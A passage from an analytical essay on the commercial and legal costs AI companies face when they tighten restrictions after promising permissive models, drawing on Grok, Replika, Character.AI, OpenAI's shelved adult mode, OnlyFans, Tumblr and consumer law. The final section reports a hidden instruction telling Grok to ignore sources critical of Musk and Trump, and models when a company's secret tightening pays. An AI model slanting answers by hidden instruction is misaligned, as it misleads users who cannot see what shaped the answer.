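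Musk was still making permissive promises while SpaceX prepared to sell shares. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that in March 2026 he said Grok's image and video tool would allow anything an R-rated film could show. That promise is broad, since an R rating permits nudity and violence. But film actors agree to appear, so xAI could keep the promise while refusing to put real people in sexual scenes without their consent.

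### Apple's threat to remove Grok

Apple had more leverage than SpaceX's ordinary shareholders because it could stop distributing the Grok app to iPhone users without a vote or a court ruling. It privately threatened to do so in January 2026. The threat became public in April, when NBC News obtained a letter Apple had sent to three US senators on 30 January.

The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found both X and Grok in breach of its rules and demanded a plan to improve their moderation. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough". After reviewing revised versions, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. It rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After further discussions, Apple approved a later version.

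Apple's finding is consistent with X's announcement of 14 January, which covered Grok inside X but did not mention the separate app. Apple's reviews put pressure on xAI to address the app as well. The Next Web suggests that Apple's demands explain xAI's confusing series of restrictions that month. They probably contributed, but Indonesia, Malaysia, Ofcom and California were acting at about the same time, so Apple's demands were not the only cause.

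xAI's permissiveness also put Apple's credibility at risk, because Apple had told customers and courts that its store was safer than downloading apps directly. In a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, the senators argued that inaction would undermine that claim and "make a mockery" of both companies' moderation. They contrasted the two stores' inaction on Grok with how quickly they had removed other apps.

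The secrecy may have made it easier for xAI to comply. Few of Grok's customers could have known that Apple had rejected its updates, so xAI could back down with little backlash from them. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) notes that users could easily bypass some of the resulting restrictions. Apple had approved a substantial but incomplete fix, and Satter and colleagues reported that NBC News found Grok still publicly generating sexualised images of actors and pop stars in April. Apple also had a financial reason to keep the app if xAI made enough changes, because it takes a commission on many subscriptions sold through its store.

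### The US government as a customer

Governments buy AI as well as regulate it. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

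In guidance issued that December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Suppliers can show compliance mostly through documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They must also give government users a way to report answers that break the principles.

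The order doesn't stop xAI from tightening Grok's rules on images. A supplier could block images that undress real people without endangering a federal contract, because such a block is not a partisan judgment. Restricting political answers is riskier. An official might regard a hate speech filter as ideological if it also blocked arguments against immigration, but a filter that stopped a model from praising Hitler would be much easier to defend.

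The neutrality principle, as worded, also rules out a deliberate conservative slant. xAI's July 2025 instruction to assume that the media are biased would be hard to reconcile with that principle unless xAI showed users the instruction. Under the order, "anti-woke" may therefore help sell a model, but it is a poor specification for one sold to the government. Enforcement will depend heavily on who is in charge, and an administration that chose a progressive example of dogma may look less hard for conservative ones.

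If an agency cancels a contract because a supplier broke the principles and failed to correct the problem, the supplier must pay for shutting the system down. A company that adds a contested political restriction after signing therefore takes a financial risk. But the risk is the same for a supplier that never called itself "anti-woke", so in the earlier model it belongs to *K*, the ordinary cost of tightening, rather than *A*, the reversal cost.

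Grok's reputation had brought it little federal business by the end of 2025. Gizmodo cites a Reuters review of that year's government inventories, which listed more than 400 AI uses with a named supplier.

| Supplier | Listed federal uses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 234 |
| Google | 33 |
| Anthropic | 26 |
| xAI | 3 |

These figures count uses rather than spending, and they exclude uses that agencies did not make public. xAI also had a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million and later received approval for use in classified military systems. Still, the table contains no evidence that agencies preferred a chatbot marketed as "anti-woke".

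The government matters far more to SpaceX as a whole. Federal agencies accounted for about a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue, or roughly $3.7 billion, mainly through contracts for launches, spacecraft and satellites. SpaceX warned investors that these relationships could depend on which party controls the presidency or Congress. A chatbot identified with one party might please the current administration but offend the next. SpaceX therefore has a long-term reason to make Grok less partisan, even if its political allies would object now.

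### Banks and creators at OnlyFans

OnlyFans, a London-based website where people sell subscriptions to their photographs and videos, is an example of strong stakeholder lock-in. By August 2021 it had about 130 million users and two million creators. It had paid creators more than $5 billion and kept 20% of sales. It also presented itself as a site for musicians and fitness trainers, but sex workers had made it famous and reasonably expected it to keep allowing their work.

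On 19 August OnlyFans announced that it would ban sexually explicit material from 1 October but still permit some nudity. Its chief executive, Tim Stokely, told the Financial Times that banks had left it no choice. He said that one bank had rejected payments connected to the company and another had closed the company's account. Creators protested that they would lose their incomes. On 25 August OnlyFans suspended the ban and said its banking partners had assured it that it could support all kinds of creators.

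OnlyFans had the self-reinforcing growth that Sydow and colleagues require. Creators brought subscribers, whose spending attracted more creators, and the site earned a share of every sale. Users spent $4.8 billion on the site in the year to November 2021, up from $2.2 billion the year before. A ban would have driven away the creators who supplied its product and many of the subscribers who paid for it.

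But the creators may not have won by themselves. If the company's explanation is accurate, it dropped the ban because the banks were no longer pressing it to impose one. The protest may have helped persuade the banks, since Stokely had publicly blamed specific ones. Either way, OnlyFans announced the ban when it feared losing its ability to pay creators, even though they depended on the site.

Payment firms have put similar pressure on AI companies. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai lost card payments because its processor would not support a site that allowed explicit AI-generated material. Civitai banned models of real people the same month. SpaceX told investors that payment processors impose contractual requirements on its AI products and on X.

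### Tumblr after its ban

The blogging site Tumblr carried out a ban like the one OnlyFans abandoned. It had tolerated pornography for years, which amounted to an implied promise to keep allowing it. In November 2018 Apple removed Tumblr's app after child sexual abuse images appeared on the site. On 3 December Tumblr announced a ban on most adult content, which took effect on 17 December.

The analytics firm SimilarWeb estimated that visits fell from 521 million in December to 370 million in February, a drop of 29%. Part of the drop is because February is three days shorter. Daily visits fell 21%, from about 16.8 million to 13.2 million. December may also be a poor baseline because some people probably visited to save their blogs or argue about the ban.

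Tumblr's sale price is even weaker evidence. Yahoo bought the site for $1.1 billion in 2013, and its later owner, Verizon, reportedly sold it for less than $3 million in August 2019. But the site was already failing commercially while it still allowed pornography. Yahoo had written off $712 million of Tumblr's value by mid-2016, more than two years before the ban.

These figures also combine the effects of a broken promise and a lost feature. People who visited Tumblr for pornography had no reason to come back once it was gone, whatever they had expected of the company. Most of the lost traffic therefore seems to belong to *K*. Matt Mullenweg, whose company had bought Tumblr, wrote in 2022 that app stores and card companies made it impractical to return to the old policy. Tumblr allowed nudity again that November but continued to ban explicit sex.

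### Which parties resist tightening

| Party | Reason to keep a permissive product | Reason to restrict it | Stronger push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Subscription revenue | Lawsuits and lost markets | Usually towards restriction |
| App stores | Commission on sales | Their own promises of safety | Towards restriction |
| Banks and payment firms | Fees | Legal and reputational risk | Towards restriction |
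| US government as a buyer | Opposition to restrictions it considers ideological | Demands for accuracy and neutrality | Against some political restrictions, but not against limits on sexual images |
| Creators who earn a living from the product | Income | Protection from misuse of their own images | Against broad bans |

Only the creators have an income that depends directly on the freedom to publish sexual material. People who pay for Replika or Grok are less able to resist a restriction, because they are mostly customers rather than suppliers, and the company keeps its product when they leave. An AI company could become more locked into allowing sexual material if it paid users for sexual characters or videos that other users bought.

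Stakeholder lock-in therefore poorly explains why xAI only partially restricted sexual images. Apple demanded stricter rules, and SpaceX's outside investors had little reason to oppose them. Musk's control of the company explains more, because he could keep Spicy mode even if most other shareholders preferred to remove it.

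## How the law treats the promise and its withdrawal

Musk can outvote SpaceX's other shareholders, but he can't stop customers or victims from suing. A company that has made a permissive promise may face lawsuits whether or not it tightens its rules, because customers can argue that it was illegal to withdraw a freedom the company had advertised, and victims can argue that it was illegal to provide it.

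### Deceptive advertising in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably. It must also be *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived.

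The claim that a model is "uncensored" would easily count as material. The FTC presumes that explicit claims matter to customers, because companies seldom pay to advertise things nobody cares about. It also accepts as evidence of materiality that a product costs more than a similar one without the feature.

It is harder to say whether the word misleads anyone. The FTC generally ignores *puffery*, exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously, and a company could argue that nobody expects an "uncensored" model to answer everything. But the FTC rejected a similar defence from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made its other exaggerated claims more believable. A company that lists the requests its rivals refuse would also struggle to dismiss "uncensored" as puffery.

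The word's several meanings add to the risk. If reasonable customers can understand an advertisement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A company that used the word to mean only political opinion could be liable to customers who reasonably expected erotica as well. Small print may not protect the company, since the FTC recognises that many people read only the headline.

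The company's best defence is that the model was uncensored when the customer subscribed. Novak found the phrase "bait and switch" in many complaints about Grok, but the FTC uses it for offers that were never genuine, so this defence would probably defeat that charge. However, the FTC also lists failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice. A company that sells a year of access to an uncensored model and restricts it after three months has arguably failed to perform.

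Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so customers have to sue under state consumer laws, many of which apply similar tests. The FTC says it will look closely before bringing a case about a cheap, frequently bought product that customers can easily judge. That description roughly fits a monthly chatbot subscription, but not Replika's $299.99 lifetime plan.

### Changing a digital service in the European Union

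EU law deals directly with companies that change a service after selling it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which member states write into their national laws, covers digital services that consumers pay for with money and many that they pay for with personal data. Its Article 19 concerns changes that go beyond what is necessary to keep the service in line with the contract. A company may make such a change to a continuing service on these conditions:

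- The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The directive's preamble mentions new technology, a larger number of users and "other important operational reasons". Safety could plausibly be one of these. A clause that lets the company change anything whenever it likes would probably fail, because it gives no reason.
- The change must not cost the customer anything extra.
- The company must explain the change clearly.
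- If the change makes the service worse for the customer in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, give its date and explain the customer's right to leave or to keep the old version.

A customer who suffers more than a minor loss from the change can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The customer loses that right if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that version still meets the directive's standards. Letting existing customers keep the old version can therefore spare a company refunds as well as complaints. Luka offered Replika's longer-standing users something similar in March 2023, but only after removing erotic role-play without warning. For EU subscribers whose contracts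 the directive covered, that lack of warning would be hard to reconcile with Article 19.

Article 8 requires a service to have the qualities that people can reasonably expect from similar services, taking into account the company's public statements, including its advertising. The company isn't responsible for a statement if it shows that it corrected the statement before the sale or that the statement couldn't have influenced the customer.

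Article 8 can also give an implied promise some legal force, because the paid service has to match any trial version the company offered beforehand. Someone who tried a chatbot, found that it wrote erotica and then subscribed might have a claim even if no advertisement had mentioned erotica. A customer who only got used to that freedom after subscribing would have a weaker claim.

### Sony's removal of "Other OS"

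The nearest precedent for withdrawing an advertised freedom is Sony's removal of "Other OS" from the PlayStation 3. The feature, available on early models, let owners install another operating system, such as Linux, and use the console as an ordinary computer. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that an update on 1 April would remove the feature "due to security concerns". Owners could refuse the update, but they would lose access to Sony's online network and to any game or film that needed the new software.

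The announcement drew more than 7,400 comments. Several repeated a report that Amazon had refunded a European customer £84, about a fifth of the console's price, after he cited EU consumer law. In the United States, owners filed seven lawsuits within three months, accusing Sony of breach of contract or warranty, false advertising, unfair competition and unauthorised access to their consoles.

A district judge dismissed the combined case, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived part of it in *In re Sony PS3 “Other OS” Litigation* (2014). The warranty claims stayed dismissed. Sony had advertised a ten-year life for the console but had never said that Other OS would last as long, and its licence warned that updates "may cause some loss of functionality". The claim that Sony broke the implied guarantee that goods suit their ordinary purposes also failed, because the owners had never alleged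 that running Linux alongside Sony's network was an ordinary purpose for a console. They had even alleged that Sony used the combination to distinguish its console from rivals. A similar claim about a permissive AI model would have the same weakness, since the model's selling point is that it does what other models won't.

The court let the false advertising claims proceed. Owners said they had read and relied on Sony's website and the box, and had paid more than they otherwise would have, which the court treated as a financial loss. It also revived a claim that the removal was unfair, because owners lost an advertised feature whether or not they installed the update. But it rejected a claim that required intent to defraud, because the owners had alleged only that Sony believed it could remove the feature, not that it was already planning to.

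The Ninth Circuit decided only whether the claims could proceed, and its decision isn't binding precedent. No court later decided whether the claims were true. According to Truth in Advertising's *PlayStation 3*, Sony first agreed to pay $55 to owners who could prove they had used Linux and $9 to some others. Courthouse News reported that a judge refused to approve that deal because owners had to meet too many requirements and the lawyers' request for $2.25 million was out of proportion to what owners would recover.

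In June 2018, eight years after *In re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* began, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a second settlement. Sony paid $3.75 million, including $1.25 million for the lawyers, and admitted no wrongdoing.

### A subscriber to an "uncensored" model

Suppose a customer pays 240 dollars or euros for a year's access to a model advertised as "uncensored". A comparable model with ordinary restrictions costs 180. After three months, the company adds a filter that blocks all erotica, which the customer had subscribed to get.

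| Law | What would have to be true | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The advertisement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material | The FTC can act against the company, but the customer can't sue under Section 5 |
| California consumer law, as applied to Sony | The customer relied on the advertisement and paid extra because of it | Up to $60, the extra paid for the year, or $45 if a court counts only the nine months lost |
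| Article 19 of the EU directive | The filter has more than a minor effect on the customer's use | The customer can leave at once and recover €180 for the nine remaining months |

European customers recover more because Article 19 lets them end the whole contract, whereas the successful argument against Sony concerned only the extra price of one feature. They also don't have to show that the advertisement was false when it appeared.

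Small changes to the facts could alter these results. If the filter blocked only sexual images of real people, the effect on a customer who used the model for political satire would probably be minor. If the company had offered existing subscribers the old version at no extra cost, the European customer would have no right to leave under Article 19. In the United States, the company would point to any warning in its terms that features might change. A similar warning helped Sony defeat the warranty claims but did not defeat the claims about advertising.

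### Whether a safety reason excuses the withdrawal

In the EU, a safety reason stated in the contract may satisfy the first condition of Article 19 for making the change. The customer's right to leave depends on how the change affects them, so even a company with an excellent safety reason has to let customers leave if the effect is bad enough, and it cannot use that reason to keep their money.

Some safety changes may fall outside Article 19. The directive requires companies to supply the security updates that keep a service up to standard, and that standard takes existing law into account. A company could argue that a filter against illegal images only keeps the service lawful, but this argument would be much weaker for a filter against legal erotica.

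The FTC's deception test contains no exception for good motives. A company can still say that its advertisement was honest if it discovered the danger after the sale, but not if it was already planning a filter. Safety matters more directly to a claim of unfairness, because under the California test that the Ninth Circuit used, a practice is unfair only if its harm to customers is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Sony's customers alleged that there were no such benefits, and Sony settled before any court could test its security concerns against that allegation.

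Customers have the weakest case when they complain about losing something illegal. Courts generally won't enforce a bargain to break the law, and a reasonable person wouldn't read "uncensored" as an offer of child abuse images. xAI could therefore have blocked such images with little fear of lawsuits from customers.

### Permissive marketing as evidence

Unlike customers, victims don't need to show that a company's marketing was false, and they may want to show that the company meant it. In a defective design claim, an advertisement for fewer restrictions can help show that the company left out a filter on purpose. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the company created a foreseeable risk. A company that boasts of answering questions its rivals refuse evidently knew that other developers saw a reason to refuse them.

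A slogan promising permissive AI doesn't prove that the company knew its product was dangerous. The company may have sincerely thought its rivals were too cautious, and on political questions it may have been right. Internal safety tests or reports of injuries would be much stronger evidence of knowledge.

Permissive marketing could occasionally help the company in court. Under Florida law, a customer who already knew a product's dangers can't win a claim that the manufacturer failed to warn of them. A company might therefore argue that the word "uncensored" was a warning. But the word is vague about what could go wrong, and a woman whose photograph a stranger alters with the product never agreed to use it.

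### The Garcia ruling and the settlements

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it continue. Her decision was an important early ruling on chatbot design. It did not find that the app had caused Setzer's death, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

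The companies argued that Character.AI was a service and therefore outside product liability law. Conway distinguished the app's design from the ideas expressed in its conversations, and treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned design defects. Garcia had complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and had characters programmed with human mannerisms. The line between design and expression may be hard to draw for a permissive product, because leaving out a filter is a design choice that allows sexual conversations, which are expression.

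The companies also argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole lawsuit. Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, but said the companies had not explained why words a language model strings together count as speech. She was "not prepared" to rule at that stage that they do. A later court could rule that they are speech, which would make it much harder to sue a company over its model's output.

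To show that the risk was known, Garcia relied heavily on events at Google. She alleged that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety policies, and that Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. Conway found these allegations sufficient to support a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character.AI distribute a defective product. A technology partner's earlier caution can therefore help support a claim against it.

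Garcia's lawyers didn't need a permissive slogan to get this far. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* cites the slogan "AI that feels alive" in its account of the app's humanlike design. Conway also allowed a claim of deceptive practices, based on characters falsely insisting that they were real people rather than on false statements about how much they would allow. She dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia.

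ABC17 News reported that the companies and founders agreed in principle on 7 January 2026 to settle with Garcia and the families in four other cases, before a jury had heard Garcia's case. It said the terms weren't available. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) says the families' central allegation was that the defendants knowingly exposed minors to an unsafe product. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

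The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it still shows other plaintiffs how to frame a complaint. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope", though he also thought such lawsuits could extinguish the AI industry. Lawsuits can also weaken a company without a verdict against it. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it cited legal pressure as one of several causes in its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai*.

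### The lawsuits over Grok's images

The suits Virginia and Oregon filed in November 2026 rely much more directly on the marketing of Grok as permissive. The states cite this advertising and the company's alleged internal guidelines to argue that the company deliberately chose weak safeguards.

These are still allegations, and no court had ruled on them by early December. SpaceX blames the users who made the images. The states might respond by citing *Garcia*, in which Conway considered the alleged design defects even though Setzer's own messages had shaped the conversations. But Setzer was a child using the product himself, whereas Grok's users were often harming someone else, so a court could reasonably give more weight to the users' responsibility.

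Virginia's claim that the company misled people about Grok's safeguards is closer to an ordinary advertising case. Under the FTC's test, claims about safety are generally material, and the state would have to show that the company's assurances were likely to mislead. SpaceX could use the permissive advertising in its defense, arguing that nobody who had seen Spicy mode would expect strict limits. Virginia could reply that people can reasonably expect a tool to make sexual images of invented adults and still refuse to undress real ones.

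### The Italian fine on Replika's owner

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. The decision is a regulator's formal finding, unlike the allegations against xAI, but the violations concerned privacy. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* reports that until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka also had no age checks, although it said it excluded minors. The authority found several deficiencies in the age checks Luka added later.

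The fine therefore didn't punish Luka for advertising erotic role-play or for removing it. The authority found that Luka had stated an age restriction without enforcing it. Luka removed erotic role-play starting on 3 February, but that couldn't undo earlier violations. The permissive product did make the missing age checks more serious, because the authority's original order had cited minors' access to sexual content.

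### Which legal risk is larger

Refunds are probably the smaller risk. Suppose a company has 100,000 European subscribers on the invented €240 plan and restricts its model after three months. If all of them leave under Article 19, the company refunds €18 million, and if a tenth leave, it refunds €1.8 million. Refunds are limited to what customers have already paid, and the company no longer has to serve those who leave.

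Claims over harm have no such limit. Virginia is seeking $2,500 per wilful violation, so if a court counted 10,000 images as separate violations, the penalty would be $25 million in that state alone. How courts will count violations is uncertain, and the settlement amounts in the Character.AI cases are not public. But if claims like these succeed even occasionally, a permissive promise will add more to *s*, the share of the harm a company pays for, than refunds add to *A*, the reversal cost. In that case, the law would usually give a company a reason to tighten sooner, even if it had to repay some customers.

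## Ways companies try to reduce the cost of tightening

A company with legal reasons to tighten restrictions can still choose how to do it, and that choice affects how much trouble its earlier promise causes. OpenAI dropped a promised feature before anyone had used it. Other companies have restricted only minors, restored an old version or changed their products without an announcement. The maker of the companion app Nomi defended its product as it was.

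### Withdrawing a feature before launch

When Altman promised erotica for verified adults in October 2025, OpenAI said it was confident it could keep minors out. The Next Web reports that the company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026.

A January meeting between OpenAI's executives and its advisers about the planned "Adult Mode" became heated, according to poweredbyai.app's *OpenAI abandons yet another side quest* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan. One adviser warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". By March OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, so the adviser was describing a legal risk as well as a moral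 one.

OpenAI planned to have software estimate users' ages instead of checking identity documents. In tests, the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's under-age users at 100 million a week, so at that rate the software would treat 12 million of them as adults. Even a 1% error rate would misclassify a million. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10%, but for users in general.

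The model was also hard to train. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added such content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. If OpenAI had discovered this after the launch, it would have had to block scenes that paying customers were already requesting.

Some employees doubted that erotica had anything to do with OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk. TechRadar's *‘This was never just about sex’* argues that a company considering a stock market listing becomes less tolerant of such products.

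OpenAI's public explanation for holding back adult mode changed within a month. In early March it said it was delaying the feature to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users", such as improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. It still believed in treating adults like adults, it said, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely and said it wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment. OpenAI didn't mention the advisers' objections in its first explanation, although executives had heard them in January.

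Users seem to have reacted more mildly to the shelving of adult mode than to the loss of GPT-4o. Protests brought GPT-4o back within days, whereas adult mode still had no launch date six months after OpenAI shelved it. The theories of loss and attachment both predict a difference, because nobody had formed a relationship with a companion in adult mode, and expecting erotica is probably a weaker reference point than having used it for months. Two postponements had also given people time to stop expecting the feature.

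But OpenAI's failure to give in is a poor measure of how angry users were. Restoring GPT-4o meant switching a finished model back on, while adult mode was unfinished and faced opposition inside the company. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images, which Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* mentions as background, had also made caution easier to defend. A proper comparison would count posts about the shelving, as researchers did for Replika and GPT-4o.

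Some users felt misled before OpenAI shelved the erotica feature. One wrote on OpenAI's community forum that Altman had promised erotica, but ChatGPT said it would never allow explicit content. A chatbot is a bad source on its maker's plans, but the user also reasonably asked what OpenAI meant by "erotica". Altman had announced the feature before the company had decided what it would contain.

A company can use this method only before launch. OpenAI also spent months on engineering and got bad publicity. It could have avoided most of this by testing the age software and the training before Altman made the promise.

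### Stating the limits together with the promise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), OpenAI committed to "intellectual freedom" and wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" provided the model isn't causing significant harm. For example, the model should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without an agenda, but it should still never give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

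This promise is permissive but states its exceptions. If OpenAI later blocks a new way of asking for bomb instructions, it is enforcing a limit it announced at the start. A customer of a model sold as "uncensored" would have better grounds to complain about a similar change.

The version OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October, two weeks after Altman's announcement, sorts its instructions by who can change them. Nobody can override *root* rules, which include the ban on helping with illegal acts. Only OpenAI can change *system* rules, and it may vary them with a user's age. Users can change most of the rest, such as the model's tone. The "red lines" that OpenAI lists for all uses of its models include weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and child abuse.

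The rule against erotica was a system rule, so OpenAI could have lifted it for verified adults without changing any fixed prohibition. In a note beside the rule, the company wrote that many users had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was "exploring" how to offer one, while "drawing a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. xAI set no such limit when it named a feature "Spicy", so it had to explain during a scandal that the feature did not allow undressing real people.

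The note also committed OpenAI to less than Altman had, since it used the word "exploring" and he had named a month for the launch. When OpenAI shelved adult mode, it broke Altman's promise but did not contradict the Model Spec.

Careful wording in a policy helps only if executives stick to it in public, because few customers are likely to read as far as the rule on erotica, and many more will have seen Altman's slogan. The findings of Huppert and colleagues suggest that customers might also trust a promise less if it has exceptions, but no experiment has compared "uncensored" with "uncensored except for the following" in an advertisement for an AI model.

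#### What OpenAI kept in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision kept the main structure, though this emphasis on judgment could have made the limits vaguer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". He disliked a shift in how OpenAI describes the purpose of root rules, which puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and illegality.

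Most of OpenAI's rules are still defaults that users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The company's broad commitments still include respect for people's freedom to form their own views, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026).

OpenAI also kept the rule that its model should be objective unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the model should not adopt a slant just because it guesses the user would like one. But in Timoneda's tests, OpenAI's model gave answers on abortion that varied with the politics users had revealed in small talk, even though objectivity was already the default. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the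 Spec, and a customer can hold that against the company only because it published the rule.

### Separating adults from minors

Separating users by age lets a company keep its promise to most paying customers while restricting minors, whose injuries cause the most public alarm. Character.AI did this when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Its subscription revenue kept growing afterwards, though it was also spending more on marketing.

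OpenAI has added restrictions for teenagers step by step. It published separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). In January 2026, it began introducing age prediction worldwide so that ChatGPT would show less violence and sexual content to users predicted to be under 18. Some adults complained that ChatGPT had classified them as teenagers.

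These adults faced tighter restrictions that OpenAI had not intended for them. Being mistakenly treated as a child would be especially annoying for someone who had been looking forward to adult mode, since the company had promised to treat adults like adults.

Age-checking software may be accurate enough to restrict teenagers but not to unlock erotica for adults. If it mistakes 12% of minors for adults, a new protection for minors still makes the other 88% safer and leaves the missed 12% no worse off. But if OpenAI launches an erotic feature using the same software, that 12% gain access to content that ChatGPT used to refuse. A company can therefore use imperfect age checks to tighten long before it can safely use them to keep a permissive promise.

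Age checks also don't protect adult users, or people whose photographs those users alter. OpenAI's advisers worried that users could become unhealthily attached to an erotic chatbot, which can happen to verified adults too.

### Notice, reasons, refunds and the old version

A company can also try to make the change easier to accept by announcing it in advance. Notice lets customers save their work, say goodbye to a companion or cancel before the next payment. EU law requires it for some changes to digital services, but there is little evidence that it reduces anger. OpenAI gave about two weeks' warning before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and users still protested. They might have protested more without the warning, as they did the previous August when they got none.

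Much of the notice OpenAI gives about changes is easy to miss. In February 2025 the company said it would stop writing a blog post for every update to the Model Spec and directed readers to the Spec's website. OpenAI records some changes in its *Model Release Notes*, where an entry for 18 August 2026 describes new guidance on teenagers' relationships with the chatbot and mentions "a few other small changes" without listing them. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives developers a dated record of changes and a list of features due for removal, which is more useful to businesses whose software depends on a model than to people who chat with one.

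Advance notice can also defeat the purpose of a restriction. If xAI had announced in December 2025 that it would block edits of real people's photographs in 30 days, users could have spent the month making those edits. Companies can reasonably give weeks of notice before removing lawful erotica, but they should block images that harm other people without notice.

There is better evidence that giving reasons for a change helps. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, people largely forgave a president who broke a promise of restraint and cited new information. Nobody has run the same test on customers of an AI company. Character.AI gave reasons when it announced its ban on minors, but it also gave notice and added age checks, so we can't tell what effect the reasons had.

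Refunds address the complaint that a customer paid for something and didn't get it, but they can't replace a companion. No study has measured whether Replika users who got their money back felt better. Sony paid PlayStation owners eight years after the first lawsuits, so that case doesn't show how a prompt refund would have worked.

Restoring the old version has the most direct support. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, users mourned less over a companion that had turned cold when they had the option to revert it. Luka restored the old version of Replika for its longer-standing customers. But this method also brings back whatever the company wanted to remove. That is tolerable when the risk falls mainly on consenting adults, but it does nothing to stop image tools from harming strangers. The company also has to maintain two versions, and newer customers may resent paying for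 the stricter one.

### Tightening without saying so

A company might avoid the cost of reversing its promise altogether if nobody notices that it has tightened its AI's restrictions. It can tighten them unnoticed by editing system prompts and filters, because users see only the AI's answers.

Character.AI may have tightened its app without announcing it. In 16 conversations with characters that offered help with mental distress, Futurism reporters said in various ways that they were suicidal. The app displayed its crisis hotline in only three, in response to two very specific phrases. Character.AI ignored the reporters' questions, but the hotline then seemed to appear more often. The test was small, and a hotline message doesn't block anything, so this was at most a mild tightening. The company may also have kept quiet because of lawsuits rather than customers' expectations, since an announcement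 could have helped plaintiffs argue that the earlier version was inadequate.

The model from earlier can show when secrecy pays. Let *q* be the chance that customers discover the change, and let *D* be the additional damage if they learn that the company hid it. An open tightening costs *K* + *A*. A secret one costs *K* + *q*(*A* + *D*) on average, so it is cheaper when

*q* < *A*/(*A* + *D*).

If *D* is $10m (an invented figure) and reversal costs $25m, secrecy is cheaper when the chance of discovery is below about 71%. If reversal costs $5m, the chance has to be below 33%. A company that has promised more freedom therefore has a stronger motive to hide its restrictions. It is also more likely to be caught, because people who choose an "uncensored" model tend to test its limits and compare results. Grok users, for example, soon found xAI's hidden instruction to ignore sources critical of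 Musk and Trump.

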